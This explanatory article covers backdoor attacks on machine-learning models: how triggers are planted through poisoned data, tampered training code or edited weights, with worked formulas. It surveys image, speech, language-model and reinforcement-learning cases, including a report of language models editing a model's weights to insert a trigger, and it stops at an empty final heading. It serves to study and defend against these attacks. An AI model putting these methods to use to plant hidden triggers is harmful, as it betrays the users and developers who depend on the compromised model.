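# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning models: how triggers are planted, and why they are hard to detect

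## What is a backdoor in a trained model?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and then it produces an output that the attacker chose in advance. In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector of US traffic signs that did about as well on ordinary photographs as one trained without a backdoor. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. A self-driving car that relied on that label might drive through the junction without stopping. Tests on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the backdoor, because ordinary stop signs have no yellow notes on them.

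### How a model learns

The detector is a neural network, a chain of arithmetic that turns an input, here the pixel values of a photograph, into a score for each possible label. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

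Training a network means searching for weights that make its answers accurate. The developer runs the network on examples with known correct answers and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the correct ones. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the computing is expensive, many users start from a network that someone else has trained and train it further on a smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. Others hire a contractor to do all the training. In both cases, someone other than the user has controlled the weights.

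The backdoor is stored in the network's weights, not as an explicit rule such as "if there is a yellow note, answer speed limit". Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side. One classifies signs, the other only looks for the note, and a final layer passes on the first network's answer unless the second has found the note. The attacker cannot deliver that arrangement because the user normally fixes the number and size of the layers beforehand. They must instead find weights that make a single network of the specified size do both jobs. To a person reading it, the resulting file of numbers looks like any other model's.

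### The four parts

Backdoors in image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots share the same four parts. The trigger is the feature or condition that switches the behaviour on, such as the yellow note. The target is the output that the attacker has paired with the trigger, such as the label "speed limit". The third part is normal behaviour on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger; if the model failed on these, the user would reject it at once. The fourth is the route by which the pairing got into the weights, which for the road signs was a set of doctored training photographs with false labels.

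*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) formally defines a backdoored model as one network that has learned two tasks. A yes-or-no test checks whether an input contains the trigger. The model gives the correct label for inputs without the trigger, and the label assigned by the attacker's rule for inputs with it. The rule may be as simple as always answering "speed limit", or it may be a different task, such as recognising particular people with a model meant to count faces.

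The definition puts two limits on the attacker. The main task and the backdoor task must share one set of possible outputs, because the network has only one output layer. Triggered inputs must also be rare among the model's ordinary inputs, because the two tasks have different correct answers for them. If a trigger appeared in half of all photographs, the backdoor would lower the model's ordinary accuracy too much to stay hidden.

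### The attacker's objective

An attacker who plants a backdoor by training is solving an ordinary training problem with a second term added. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write it down for language models, and the same expression serves for images. Slightly simplified, the attacker chooses θ to minimise the average of

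L( f(x; θ), y ) + λ · L( f(x′; θ), t )

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and f(x; θ) is its output on input x. L is the loss, x is a clean input with correct answer y, and x′ is an input containing the trigger, with the attacker's target t. An honest developer would minimise only the first term. The second term is small when the model gives the target on triggered inputs, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much this term counts. Training would ignore the backdoor if λ were zero, and will lose accuracy on clean inputs to achieve it if λ is very large.

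Even if an attacker only adds examples to someone else's dataset, the victim's training program still minimises this formula. Let p be the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, and suppose each of those examples carries the trigger and the target. The average loss over the whole set is then (1 − p) times the average clean loss plus p times the average triggered loss. Up to a constant factor, this is the expression above with λ = p/(1 − p), so the poisoning rate sets λ. If the attacker controls 1% of the examples, λ is about 0.01.

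Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that with a bad value of λ the network fails to learn one of the two tasks, and their attacker never sees the training run and so cannot adjust λ. Their method therefore computes a separate gradient for each loss during training and picks the mixture of the two whose combined gradient is shortest. This gives a direction that lowers both losses, wherever one exists.

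### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target. Careful authors, such as Wang, Lu and Li (2026) in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, calculate the attack success rate using only inputs whose correct answer is not the target.

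On a test set of 10,000 photographs in ten equal classes, a classifier without a backdoor might make 500 mistakes (95.0% accuracy) and a backdoored one 520 (94.8%). If an attacker adds the trigger to the 9,000 photographs outside the target class, the backdoored classifier might assign 8,730 of them to the target class, an attack success rate of 97%.

Twenty mistakes are hard to notice. If the photographs are a random sample, a measured accuracy near 95% varies by chance by about 0.2 points (one standard error), and a user who has bought a model has no backdoor-free version to compare it with. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user accepts any model above some minimum accuracy, and both classifiers would pass if that minimum were 94%.

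Leaving out photographs from the target class changes the baseline for the attack success rate. A classifier with 95% accuracy, no backdoor and no response to the trigger would still place about 1,000 of the 10,000 triggered photographs in the target class, nearly all of them correctly, and would appear to have an attack success rate of 10%. Without the target class, the rate drops to about 0.6%, assuming that the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels.

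Wang and colleagues report a real case with figures close to these. They started with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that sorted news articles into four categories with 95.35% accuracy. They had another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, edit its weights so that adding the word "flag" to an article would make the model label it Sports. Clean accuracy after the edit was 95.16%, a loss of about 14 articles in 7,600. The edited model labelled all 1,710 triggered articles Sports, up from 0.58% before the edit. The false positive rate, which is the share of clean articles from the other categories that the model labels Sports, rose from 0.28% to 0.48%. Wang and colleagues track this rate because a model that had become more likely to choose Sports in general would also score well on triggered articles.

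### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training to make a model err. Nobody has tampered with the model itself, and Gu and colleagues regard such inputs as bugs in honest networks. For example, an earlier attack on stop signs used sticker patterns computed to fool an existing honest network, whereas a backdoor attacker picks a sticker first and then trains the network to respond to it.

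Simple backdoors resemble universal perturbations, which are single patterns that push almost any image towards one label in an unmodified model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede that a simple pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect and requires more of the attacker, who must change the model as well as the input. But changing the model lets the attacker choose the trigger, which can be a single pixel or a feature that already occurs in some inputs, and use it to make the model perform a different task. An earlier demonstration that got an unmodified model to perform a different task needed a perturbation over almost 90% of the image. Defenders cannot conclude that a model is backdoored just because a small pattern forces one label, since clean models can have such patterns too.

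For language models, the corresponding input attacks are jailbreak suffixes, strings that get a model past its safety training, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model processes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) distinguishes these attacks from weight edits by what the attacker changes. A weight edit alters the model file used in every later run, while an input attack supplies particular content at run time.

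Some attackers poison training data only to make a model worse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning. In an early case, researchers wrote spam messages full of words from legitimate mail, and filters that learned from them began to block legitimate mail. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose such an attack because they fall so far. By contrast, a backdoor attacker tries to keep those metrics intact. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice than availability poisoning because it changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs, but it has no trigger that the attacker could add to new ones.

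Conditional behaviour that the developer intended is much harder to separate from a backdoor. Gu and colleagues point out that singling out inputs with a certain property and handling them differently is a normal use of a neural network. For example, a developer might lock a model with a password, so that it refuses every request unless the prompt contains the right word. Mahmoud and colleagues include a password-locked model among the backdoors they plant by fine-tuning, though its trigger restores helpful answers while the other triggers produce bad ones. The weights don't record who wanted the condition or who knew about it. Whether it counts as a backdoor depends on what the developer told the people who rely on the model, so a technical examination can at most find the condition, and somebody then has to compare it with what the developer declared.

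### The routes in

Attackers can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, the training procedure or the finished weights, and each route requires a different kind of access.

Data poisoning, the insertion or alteration of training examples, requires the least inside access. The attacker must influence some of the examples but does not need to see the training code or the weights. Computer-vision researchers have studied this method most, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Data poisoning fails where the developer generates the data internally or guards it well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of images from secure cameras.

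NIST also requires the attacker to control inputs at the time of use, because someone has to put the trigger there. This holds for stickers but not for every trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models so that one person's natural voice set off the planted behaviour. With Whisper-medium, an OpenAI transcription model, 90.2% of new clips of that speaker produced the planted phrase, compared with 1.7% of clips of other speakers. The attacker in this scenario never touches the recordings, because the victim supplies the trigger by talking.

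An attacker who controls the training procedure has more options. In the simplest case, described by Gu and colleagues, the user sends a contractor a dataset and a specification of the network, and the contractor adds examples or changes the settings of the learning algorithm before returning the trained weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider a weaker attacker, who has only managed to insert malicious code into the loss function of a shared software library. This attacker sees neither the data nor the resulting model. During training, the altered function makes triggered copies of the examples passing through it and adds a backdoor term to the loss. The stored dataset stays clean, so inspecting every example in it would reveal nothing. Reviewing the code would work better, but when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the tests that came with three popular libraries, those tests checked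 only the dimensions of the loss and never its values.

The last route is to edit a trained model's weights directly, without further training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that researchers had treated poisoning as the whole attack, when it is only one way of changing weights. They altered the weights of trained image classifiers, using a few sample images as a guide. Across four datasets and four network designs, their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. BadEdit, a method described in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), applies the idea to language models. It writes the link between trigger and target into particular layers, much as other editing methods write in a single fact. Such an attacker needs white-box access, which is the ability to read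 a model's weights and code, and must also have permission to overwrite the weights. Black-box access, which only allows sending queries and seeing the answers, is not enough.

Until recently, editing weights by hand took expertise. Wang and colleagues asked five general-purpose language models to do it, giving each the weights and a written instruction. The language models had no task data and could neither run the target model nor compute its gradients. All five put a working backdoor into a small digit classifier, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, in one case by changing 0.02% of the weights. Screening the training data can't catch such an edit, because the dataset and the training run may both be clean. A defender has to examine the finished model, and a customer who can only query a model on someone else's servers can't inspect its weights.

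## How do a few poisoned examples plant a backdoor in a classifier?

In the simplest method, the attacker copies some ordinary examples, such as photographs of stop signs, and adds the trigger to each copy, say a yellow square near the bottom of the sign. They label the copies with the target class, "speed limit", and put them into the training set. When the developer trains the network as usual, the network learns to associate the trigger with the target label because doing so lowers the loss on the copies. Researchers call this dirty-label poisoning because the labels on the poisoned examples are wrong.

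### The experiments of 2017

Gu and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits before they turned to road signs. Their network read the digits with 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They planted a backdoor for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and they missed the target on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In another version, the pixel made the network answer with the next digit up, whatever the digit was. That worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network.

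The road-sign data consisted of 8,612 photographs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, and the backdoored networks labelled between 90% and 94% of stop signs bearing it as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3% with the yellow square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned examples. A buyer who looked only at the average would have missed a larger loss in the target class, where accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb and to 82.9% with the yellow square.

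These experiments did not establish how little poison is enough. Gu and colleagues took the role of a dishonest contractor who could poison as much of the training data as they liked, and in some runs they also adjusted the training settings. They reported that the digit attack still worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set, were enough.

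In the other early study, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker who knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add a few examples, as an insider on a data-collection team might. They tested the attack on a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto other people's faces and labelled the images as the person they wanted to impersonate. With 57 such images in the training set, the network identified about 90% of faces wearing the sunglasses as that person. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning, and other glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

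An attacker who only wants the network to misidentify the person in one particular photograph can use even fewer examples. Chen and colleagues added five slightly noisy copies of a single photograph to the training data under the wrong name. In all ten repetitions, the network then gave that name to the original and to every new noisy copy.

The 57 poisoned images were fewer than one in 10,000 of the dataset, but they made up about a tenth of the examples for the target, because the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images. The choice of trigger also mattered. When the attacker blended the glasses into the training images so faintly that people would hardly notice them, 57 images were still enough for purple sunglasses, but the same number gave an attack success rate of only 7.25% for large black-framed reading glasses. The black frames needed about ten times as many images,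 perhaps because they cover less of the face.

### A worked example with one extra weight

A very small classifier shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose it only has to decide whether a sign is a speed limit, and it computes the score

s = w·x + v·t

Here x is a list of ordinary features of the photograph and w holds their weights. The number t is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise, and v is its weight. The classifier turns the score into a probability of "speed limit" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 0.5. With the usual loss for such classifiers, an example's gradient for v is

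(probability − label) · t

where the label is 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for anything else.

Every clean photograph has t = 0, so its gradient for v is exactly zero. Only the poisoned examples change v, no matter how many clean photographs are in the training set.

Suppose a stop sign's ordinary features give a score of −4, which is a probability of about 0.02 for "speed limit". If the sign has the yellow square and the false label "speed limit", its gradient for v is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. Training moves v against the gradient, so v rises. At v = 4 the sign with the square has a score of 0, and at v = 9 it has a score of +5, a probability of about 0.99. A clean stop sign still has a score of −4 + 9·0 = −4.

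The poisoned examples also affect w, because they contain ordinary stop-sign features with the wrong label. This can lower clean accuracy, but the effect fades because the gradient for w contains the same factor, probability minus label, which shrinks from −0.98 to about −0.007 as v grows to 9. By then the model predicts the false labels from the trigger, and the poisoned examples hardly change w.

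If nothing held v back, a single poisoned example would eventually be enough. Most training programs do hold weights back, by adding a penalty for large ones. Suppose the program minimises the average loss plus (c/2)·v², with c = 0.0001, and suppose for simplicity that w stays fixed. Then v settles where the penalty balances the poisoned examples:

c·v = p · (1 − probability)

where p is the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, v settles near 6.6 and the triggered stop sign gets a probability of 0.93. At 0.1% the probability is 0.57, barely enough to change the answer. At 0.01%, v stays just below 1, the probability is 0.05, and the backdoor has failed.

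If the program sums the losses instead of averaging them, and the penalty stays the same, the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on the size of the clean dataset. So the poisoning rate alone is a poor predictor of whether an attack will work.

### One poisoned example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in these models. Earlier proofs either required many poisoned examples or assumed an attacker who knew all the training data. Here the attacker knows only general facts, such as the size of the training set, the learning method and a limit on the vector length of a clean input.

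Planting a backdoor is easiest when clean data never varies in some direction, as in the worked example. Peinemann and colleagues analyse a linear classifier that minimises ½ times the squared length of its weights, plus C times the sum of the losses. An example's loss falls to zero once its score is 1 or more on the correct side. Suppose one poisoned example lies at distance r along the unused direction, and let v be the weight there. The example pushes v up with a force of C·r and the penalty pulls it back with a force of v, so the two balance at v = C·r. The example's own score would then be v·r = C·r², which exceeds 1 if r is greater than 1/√C. At that distance, a single example is guaranteed to plant the backdoor. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the resulting classifier treats every clean input exactly as it would have without the poison.

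In this version, t can be greater than 1. If clean scores always lie between −B and B, the attacker can add B copies of the poison pattern to any input at test time. This raises the input's score by at least B, which is enough to move it to the target's side.

An attacker who knows of no unused direction can pick one at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given data point, but the small overlaps add up over the whole dataset, and the poisoned example has to outweigh them. The length it needs therefore grows with the number of clean examples. With 1,000 clean examples and an overlap (cosine) of up to 0.1 each, the worst-case formula gives a length about 100 times that of the longest clean input, which would be obvious in a plot of the data. In tests on spam, digit and photograph datasets, much shorter examples reached 100% attack success.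 Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether their example would get past an outlier filter.

### What changes in a deep network

A deep network receives pixels rather than t, so it has to learn to detect the trigger along with everything else. This is easy for the single bright pixel in the digit images, because that pixel is dark in all clean images and its value is practically t. Gu and colleagues found that the first layer of their digit network had developed filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the image) devoted to the trigger.

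The road-sign network showed no such filters in its first layer, probably because the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles and the network had to build the detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. The later layers therefore received something close to t and could give it a large weight.

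A stronger trigger also makes the attack succeed more often, roughly as the linear formula predicts. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern of random pixels into 115 training images at 20% strength. On new faces, the attack success rate was 2% with the pattern at 10% strength, 54% at 20% and 97% at 50%. An attacker can therefore keep the trigger faint in the training set, where someone may look, and make it stronger during the attack.

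A backdoor can slightly reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because the part of the network that detects the trigger shares weights with the rest, and a faint trigger may be hard to distinguish from no trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon cat at 2% strength into 1,154 training images, clean accuracy fell from 97.83% to 95.59%. When they blended a random pattern at 20% strength into the same number of images, it fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

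The training routine can also accidentally remove the trigger. Developers commonly flip and crop training images at random to add variety. Turner and colleagues found that this made a trigger pattern in one corner essentially useless. When they copied the pattern into all four corners, the attack worked better than it had without flipping and cropping.

Peinemann and colleagues extend their proof to deep networks, but only if the layers are wide enough, the weights start out random and training changes them by a bounded amount. The attacker must also know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned example.

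### Poison with correct labels

A weakness of dirty-label poisoning is that a person who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see the mistake. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using only examples whose labels look right.

Turner and colleagues tried adding the trigger only to CIFAR-10 images that really belonged to the target class, and the attack mostly failed. Even when a quarter of the target class carried the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

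The small classifier above shows why. The ordinary features of a genuine speed-limit sign might give it a score of +4, which is already a probability of 0.98. If the trigger is added to this sign, the gradient for v is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, about 55 times weaker than the gradient from a mislabelled stop sign. Because the trigger can barely improve the prediction, the network learns almost nothing about it.

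Turner and colleagues therefore made the images hard to classify before adding the trigger, while keeping them recognisable to a person. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, used the technique behind adversarial examples to alter each image in the way that most increased the loss of a separately trained network. They limited the total change to a length of 300, or about 5 units out of 255 for each colour value if spread evenly. All the altered images they inspected still matched their labels. In the small classifier, the alteration takes the ordinary score from +4 to something like −4, and the strong gradient for v returns.

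With 75 altered images carrying the trigger, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Adding the trigger to fewer than 300 unaltered images had no effect. A less visible trigger required about 300 altered images, or 0.6% of the training set. Wherever this faint trigger worked on more than 20% of test images, a fully visible one at test time worked on nearly all of them. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change, except when every training image of the target class carried the trigger. The network then misclassified every image of that class that lacked the trigger.

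That exception is good evidence for the explanation, since a network that had also learned what the target class looks like would have recognised some of it. The training loss also supports it. Throughout training, the loss was as low on poisoned images as on clean ones, or lower, but it stayed high on the same poisoned images with the trigger removed.

The trigger must be not only easy to learn but also strong enough to outweigh conflicting features in the images the attacker wants to use later. Turner and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the poisoned images helped the attack, while adding a lot hurt it. A very noisy image has no features that conflict with its label, so the network can learn to rely on the trigger only when other features are absent. The features in a clear photograph of a dog will then override the trigger. Dirty-label poisoning avoids this problem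 because its images show clear features of another class.

All this requires more of the attacker. Turner and colleagues mostly assumed an attacker who knows the victim's type of network and has similar data. When they computed the alterations on a different type of network with different data, the attack was somewhat weaker but still beat the naive version. Later attacks apply the idea beyond images. In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) alter correctly labelled speech recordings until a network represents them internally much like recordings from another class that contain the trigger.

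### Spare capacity

The linear example works because clean data leaves v undetermined. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turns this observation into a general condition for when a backdoor is possible. The condition is based on the learning problem's memorisation capacity, defined for a learner that chooses from a fixed set of classifiers. This capacity is the largest number of separate regions of input space that the learner could label in any way while still agreeing with the true labelling rule on ordinary data with probability 1.

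Counting only the regions that an attacker can reach by adding a trigger, Manoj and Blum prove that a successful poisoning attack exists if the capacity is at least one, and that no attack meets their definition of success if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

A linear classifier with d input features has a capacity of at least d − s if its data occupies only s dimensions. The classifier with the yellow square has one unused dimension, t, so it has room for at least one backdoor. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has zero capacity if ordinary data fills the whole region where inputs can lie, because any move of the boundary would then mislabel some ordinary inputs.

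More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the data leaves no gaps. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label switches twice along the line, and the learner may choose any rule with up to ten switches. The capacity is then at least four, because the eight spare switches form four pairs, and each pair can change the label at one point and change it back immediately after.

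The number of poisoned examples Manoj and Blum need depends on how complex the learner's classifiers are and how reliable the backdoor has to be, but not on the amount of clean data. The poisoning rate can therefore shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, though Peinemann and colleagues point out that the number of poisoned examples may still be large.

The assumptions behind these results are that there are two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data, and that one of the available classifiers labels all ordinary data correctly. The trigger never changes an input's true label, and the poisoned examples are mislabeled. The attacker is also assumed to know the data distribution and the true labeling rule. However, a random trigger works without that knowledge for linear classifiers with far more dimensions than the data uses.

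The definition of success is also strict, since it requires some classifier to fit all the clean and poisoned examples without error. A capacity of zero therefore doesn't rule out attacks that slightly reduce accuracy on clean examples, as Gu and colleagues' bomb-sticker attack did.

The attack also depends on the learner choosing a classifier only by its number of training errors. Manoj and Blum show that a learner can do better if a known, clear margin separates the two classes and the learner limits the size of its weights accordingly. If the trigger changes inputs by no more than that margin and the training set contains enough poison, no permitted classifier fits all the examples with the required margin, and this failure is a sign of poisoning. The penalty in the worked example had a similar effect when it kept v below 1.

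A network does not always learn a backdoor that it has the capacity to learn. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor with 75 mislabelled images, so their network clearly had enough capacity. But for most classes, the same kind of network did not reliably learn the backdoor from 1,250 correctly labelled images with the trigger on them.

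## How does the same attack work on agents trained by reward?

In reinforcement learning, the training data contains no correct answers. A program called an agent observes the state of its environment, such as the current picture in a video game, and chooses an action, such as moving a paddle left. The environment returns a number, the reward, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and in modern systems it is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. The value of a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

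A backdoor in an agent trained by reward has the same four parts as one in a classifier. The trigger is a change to the state the agent observes, such as a patch of pixels in a corner of the screen. The target is an action, such as "move right". Normal behaviour means that, without the trigger, the agent scores about as well as one trained without poisoning. Researchers report this score, called the benign return, in place of clean accuracy. The biggest difference is how the backdoor gets into the weights. The attacker has no labels to falsify and must make the target action earn reward, so they usually alter rewards as well as states. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps they alter. Developers also train chatbots with rewards based on people's preferences, and attackers can poison the preference data too.

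### Backdoors in Atari games

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents learning six Atari games, including Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch to the state, then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other.

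The penalty matters as much as the bonus because the training method reinforces actions that do better than the average action in the same state. If every action in a triggered state earned +1, the agent would learn that triggered states are good, but it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents choose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was on the screen. In Breakout, the backdoored agent lost a life after 24 triggered states on average, while a normally trained agent shown the same patch lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 states and the normal one 613, a small difference given that both figures varied by several hundred from run to run. In this version, the attacker also overwrote some of the agent's actions during training to make sure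 it tried the target action. An attacker who could alter only states and rewards was almost as effective, and the agent lost a life after 26 triggered states.

Kiourti and colleagues also rewarded the agent for taking random actions whenever it saw the patch. This required more poisoned training data, but the agent failed just as quickly, after about 20 states in Breakout.

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

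An action affects later rewards as well as the immediate one, and a bonus of +1 may not make up for the damage. Suppose the agent is in a triggered state. The ordinary action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 10, while the target action earns +1 and leads to a state worth only 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

ordinary action: 0 + 0.99 · 10 = 9.90

target action: 1 + 0.99 · 5 = 5.95

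The agent loses 3.95 by taking the target action, so it learns to avoid it. A penalty of −1 for the ordinary action only narrows the gap between the two actions to 2.95.

The attacker could use a larger bonus and penalty, and 2.5 would be just enough in this example. But Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that no fixed amount works for every task. In one of their counterexamples, the target action ends the episode at once, while the other action lets the agent continue, meet the trigger again and collect the bonus many more times. Raising the bonus therefore makes continuing more attractive too, and if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the agent prefers to continue however large the bonus is.

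In their other counterexample, an agent can reach the finish by a short path or a long one. The short path is better without poisoning, but a fixed bonus can make the long path better because it offers more chances to meet the trigger. The backdoored agent then takes the long path even when the trigger is absent, and its owner may notice the lower score.

### Rewards that cancel the future

The solution in SleeperNets is to make the altered reward depend on what comes next. If the agent moves from a triggered state to a next state s′, with estimated value V(s′), the attacker sets the reward to

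1 − γ · V(s′) for the target action

0 − γ · V(s′) for any other action

When the training program calculates what an action was worth, it adds γ · V(s′) for the future. This cancels the γ · V(s′) that the attacker subtracted from the reward, leaving 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else, so any harm the target action does later no longer counts against it. In the example, the target action receives a reward of 1 − 4.95 = −3.95 and the ordinary action receives −9.90. Adding back 4.95 and 9.90 gives totals of 1 and 0.

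The triggered state is now worth 1, while the same state without the trigger is worth 9.90, so whichever action led there would look like a mistake to the agent. To keep the values of clean states unchanged, the attacker raises the reward of the previous step by 0.99 · (9.90 − 1), or about 8.81.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy for the altered task is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and optimal in clean states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. Any training method that finds the best policy will therefore find one that has the backdoor and otherwise behaves normally. The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that each comes from exactly one clean state and that the attacker knows the true values. They also don't cover training that stops short of the best policy, as training with deep networks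 often does.

In practice the attacker has to estimate the values. They wait until the agent has finished an episode, add up the discounted rewards that followed each step, and alter a few steps in the stored record before the agent learns from it. This requires access to the machine that runs the training.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on two Atari games, a car-racing game, a motorway-merging simulator, a simulated robot car and a simulated bitcoin trader. The attacker could alter between 0.005% and 0.5% of the steps, depending on the task. The attack success rate was 100% on all six tasks, and without the trigger the agents earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. A version of the TrojDRL attack without forced actions had a success rate of 57% in the merging simulator. In car racing its success rate was 73%, but the agent's return without the trigger fell to about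 a quarter of normal.

The car-racing game also gives the clearest evidence that the value term matters. Without it, the larger of two bonuses gave a success rate of 22%. The rate rose to 74% with the term at half strength and 100% at full strength. The term is not always necessary, since a large enough bonus worked without it in the merging simulator.

### Keeping the rewards within range

The cancelling rewards can be so large that they are easy to spot. Rewards in the Atari game Q*bert lie between 0 and 1, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced altered rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a defender can catch both attacks on Q*bert, with no false alarms, by flagging any reward outside the normal range. Many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range.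 When the researchers forced the attacks to stay within it, SleeperNets' success rate fell to 56% on Q*bert, 0% on Frogger and 1.5% in the merging simulator.

Q-Incept, a new attack, falsifies the record of what the agent did. It finds steps where the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the worked example, suppose the agent took the ordinary action and reached the state worth 10. In the altered record, the target action leads to that state and earns the maximum reward of 1. The target action now appears to be worth 1 + 9.90 = 10.90, more than the ordinary action's 9.90, and every reward stays within the normal range.

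Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time in five of seven environments, at poisoning rates of 0.1% to 0.3%. In a simulation of defending a computer network, it succeeded 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, but less than 5% of the time without the falsified actions. The merging simulator was the hardest environment, with 62% success at a poisoning rate of 10%. Rewards there are never negative, so the attacker cannot punish other actions, and a crash ends the episode immediately. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the design of a task might limit backdoors.

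### A simulator that punishes disobedience

All these attackers could change the agent's rewards. Robotics researchers often train agents in a simulator that someone else wrote but compute the rewards in their own code, so a malicious simulator developer cannot see or change them. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the developer can still plant a backdoor, using an attack called Daze.

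The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state that it returns. If the agent responds with anything other than the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for the next few steps. The agent falls over or misses its goal, and the victim's own reward code gives it a low score. If the agent chooses the target action, the simulator skips that step and returns the clean state. During training, therefore, the target action never does harm in a triggered state, even if it would cause a crash in the real world.

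This attacker needs to know only that random behaviour does badly at the task. Under that assumption, Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy optimal in the malicious simulator always takes the target action when it sees the trigger and is also optimal in the honest version. In three simulated robot tasks with a 1% poisoning rate, Daze succeeded between 92% and 99% of the time, with no clear loss of ordinary performance. SleeperNets, which the researchers had to adapt because robot actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces, succeeded at most 7.5% of the time. On four Atari games, Daze succeeded at least 97% of the time.

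The researchers then moved two backdoored policies onto physical robots. One robot normally let another pass at a crossing, but with the trigger present it accelerated and crashed. The other, which was carrying a ball to a table, turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These runs show that the behaviour can survive the move from simulator to hardware, but not how often, because the published comparison of the first robot's speeds covers only two runs. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also demonstrates a backdoor on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3, using printed triggers. In that paper, the attacker can change only part of what the robot senses.

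### An opponent as the trigger

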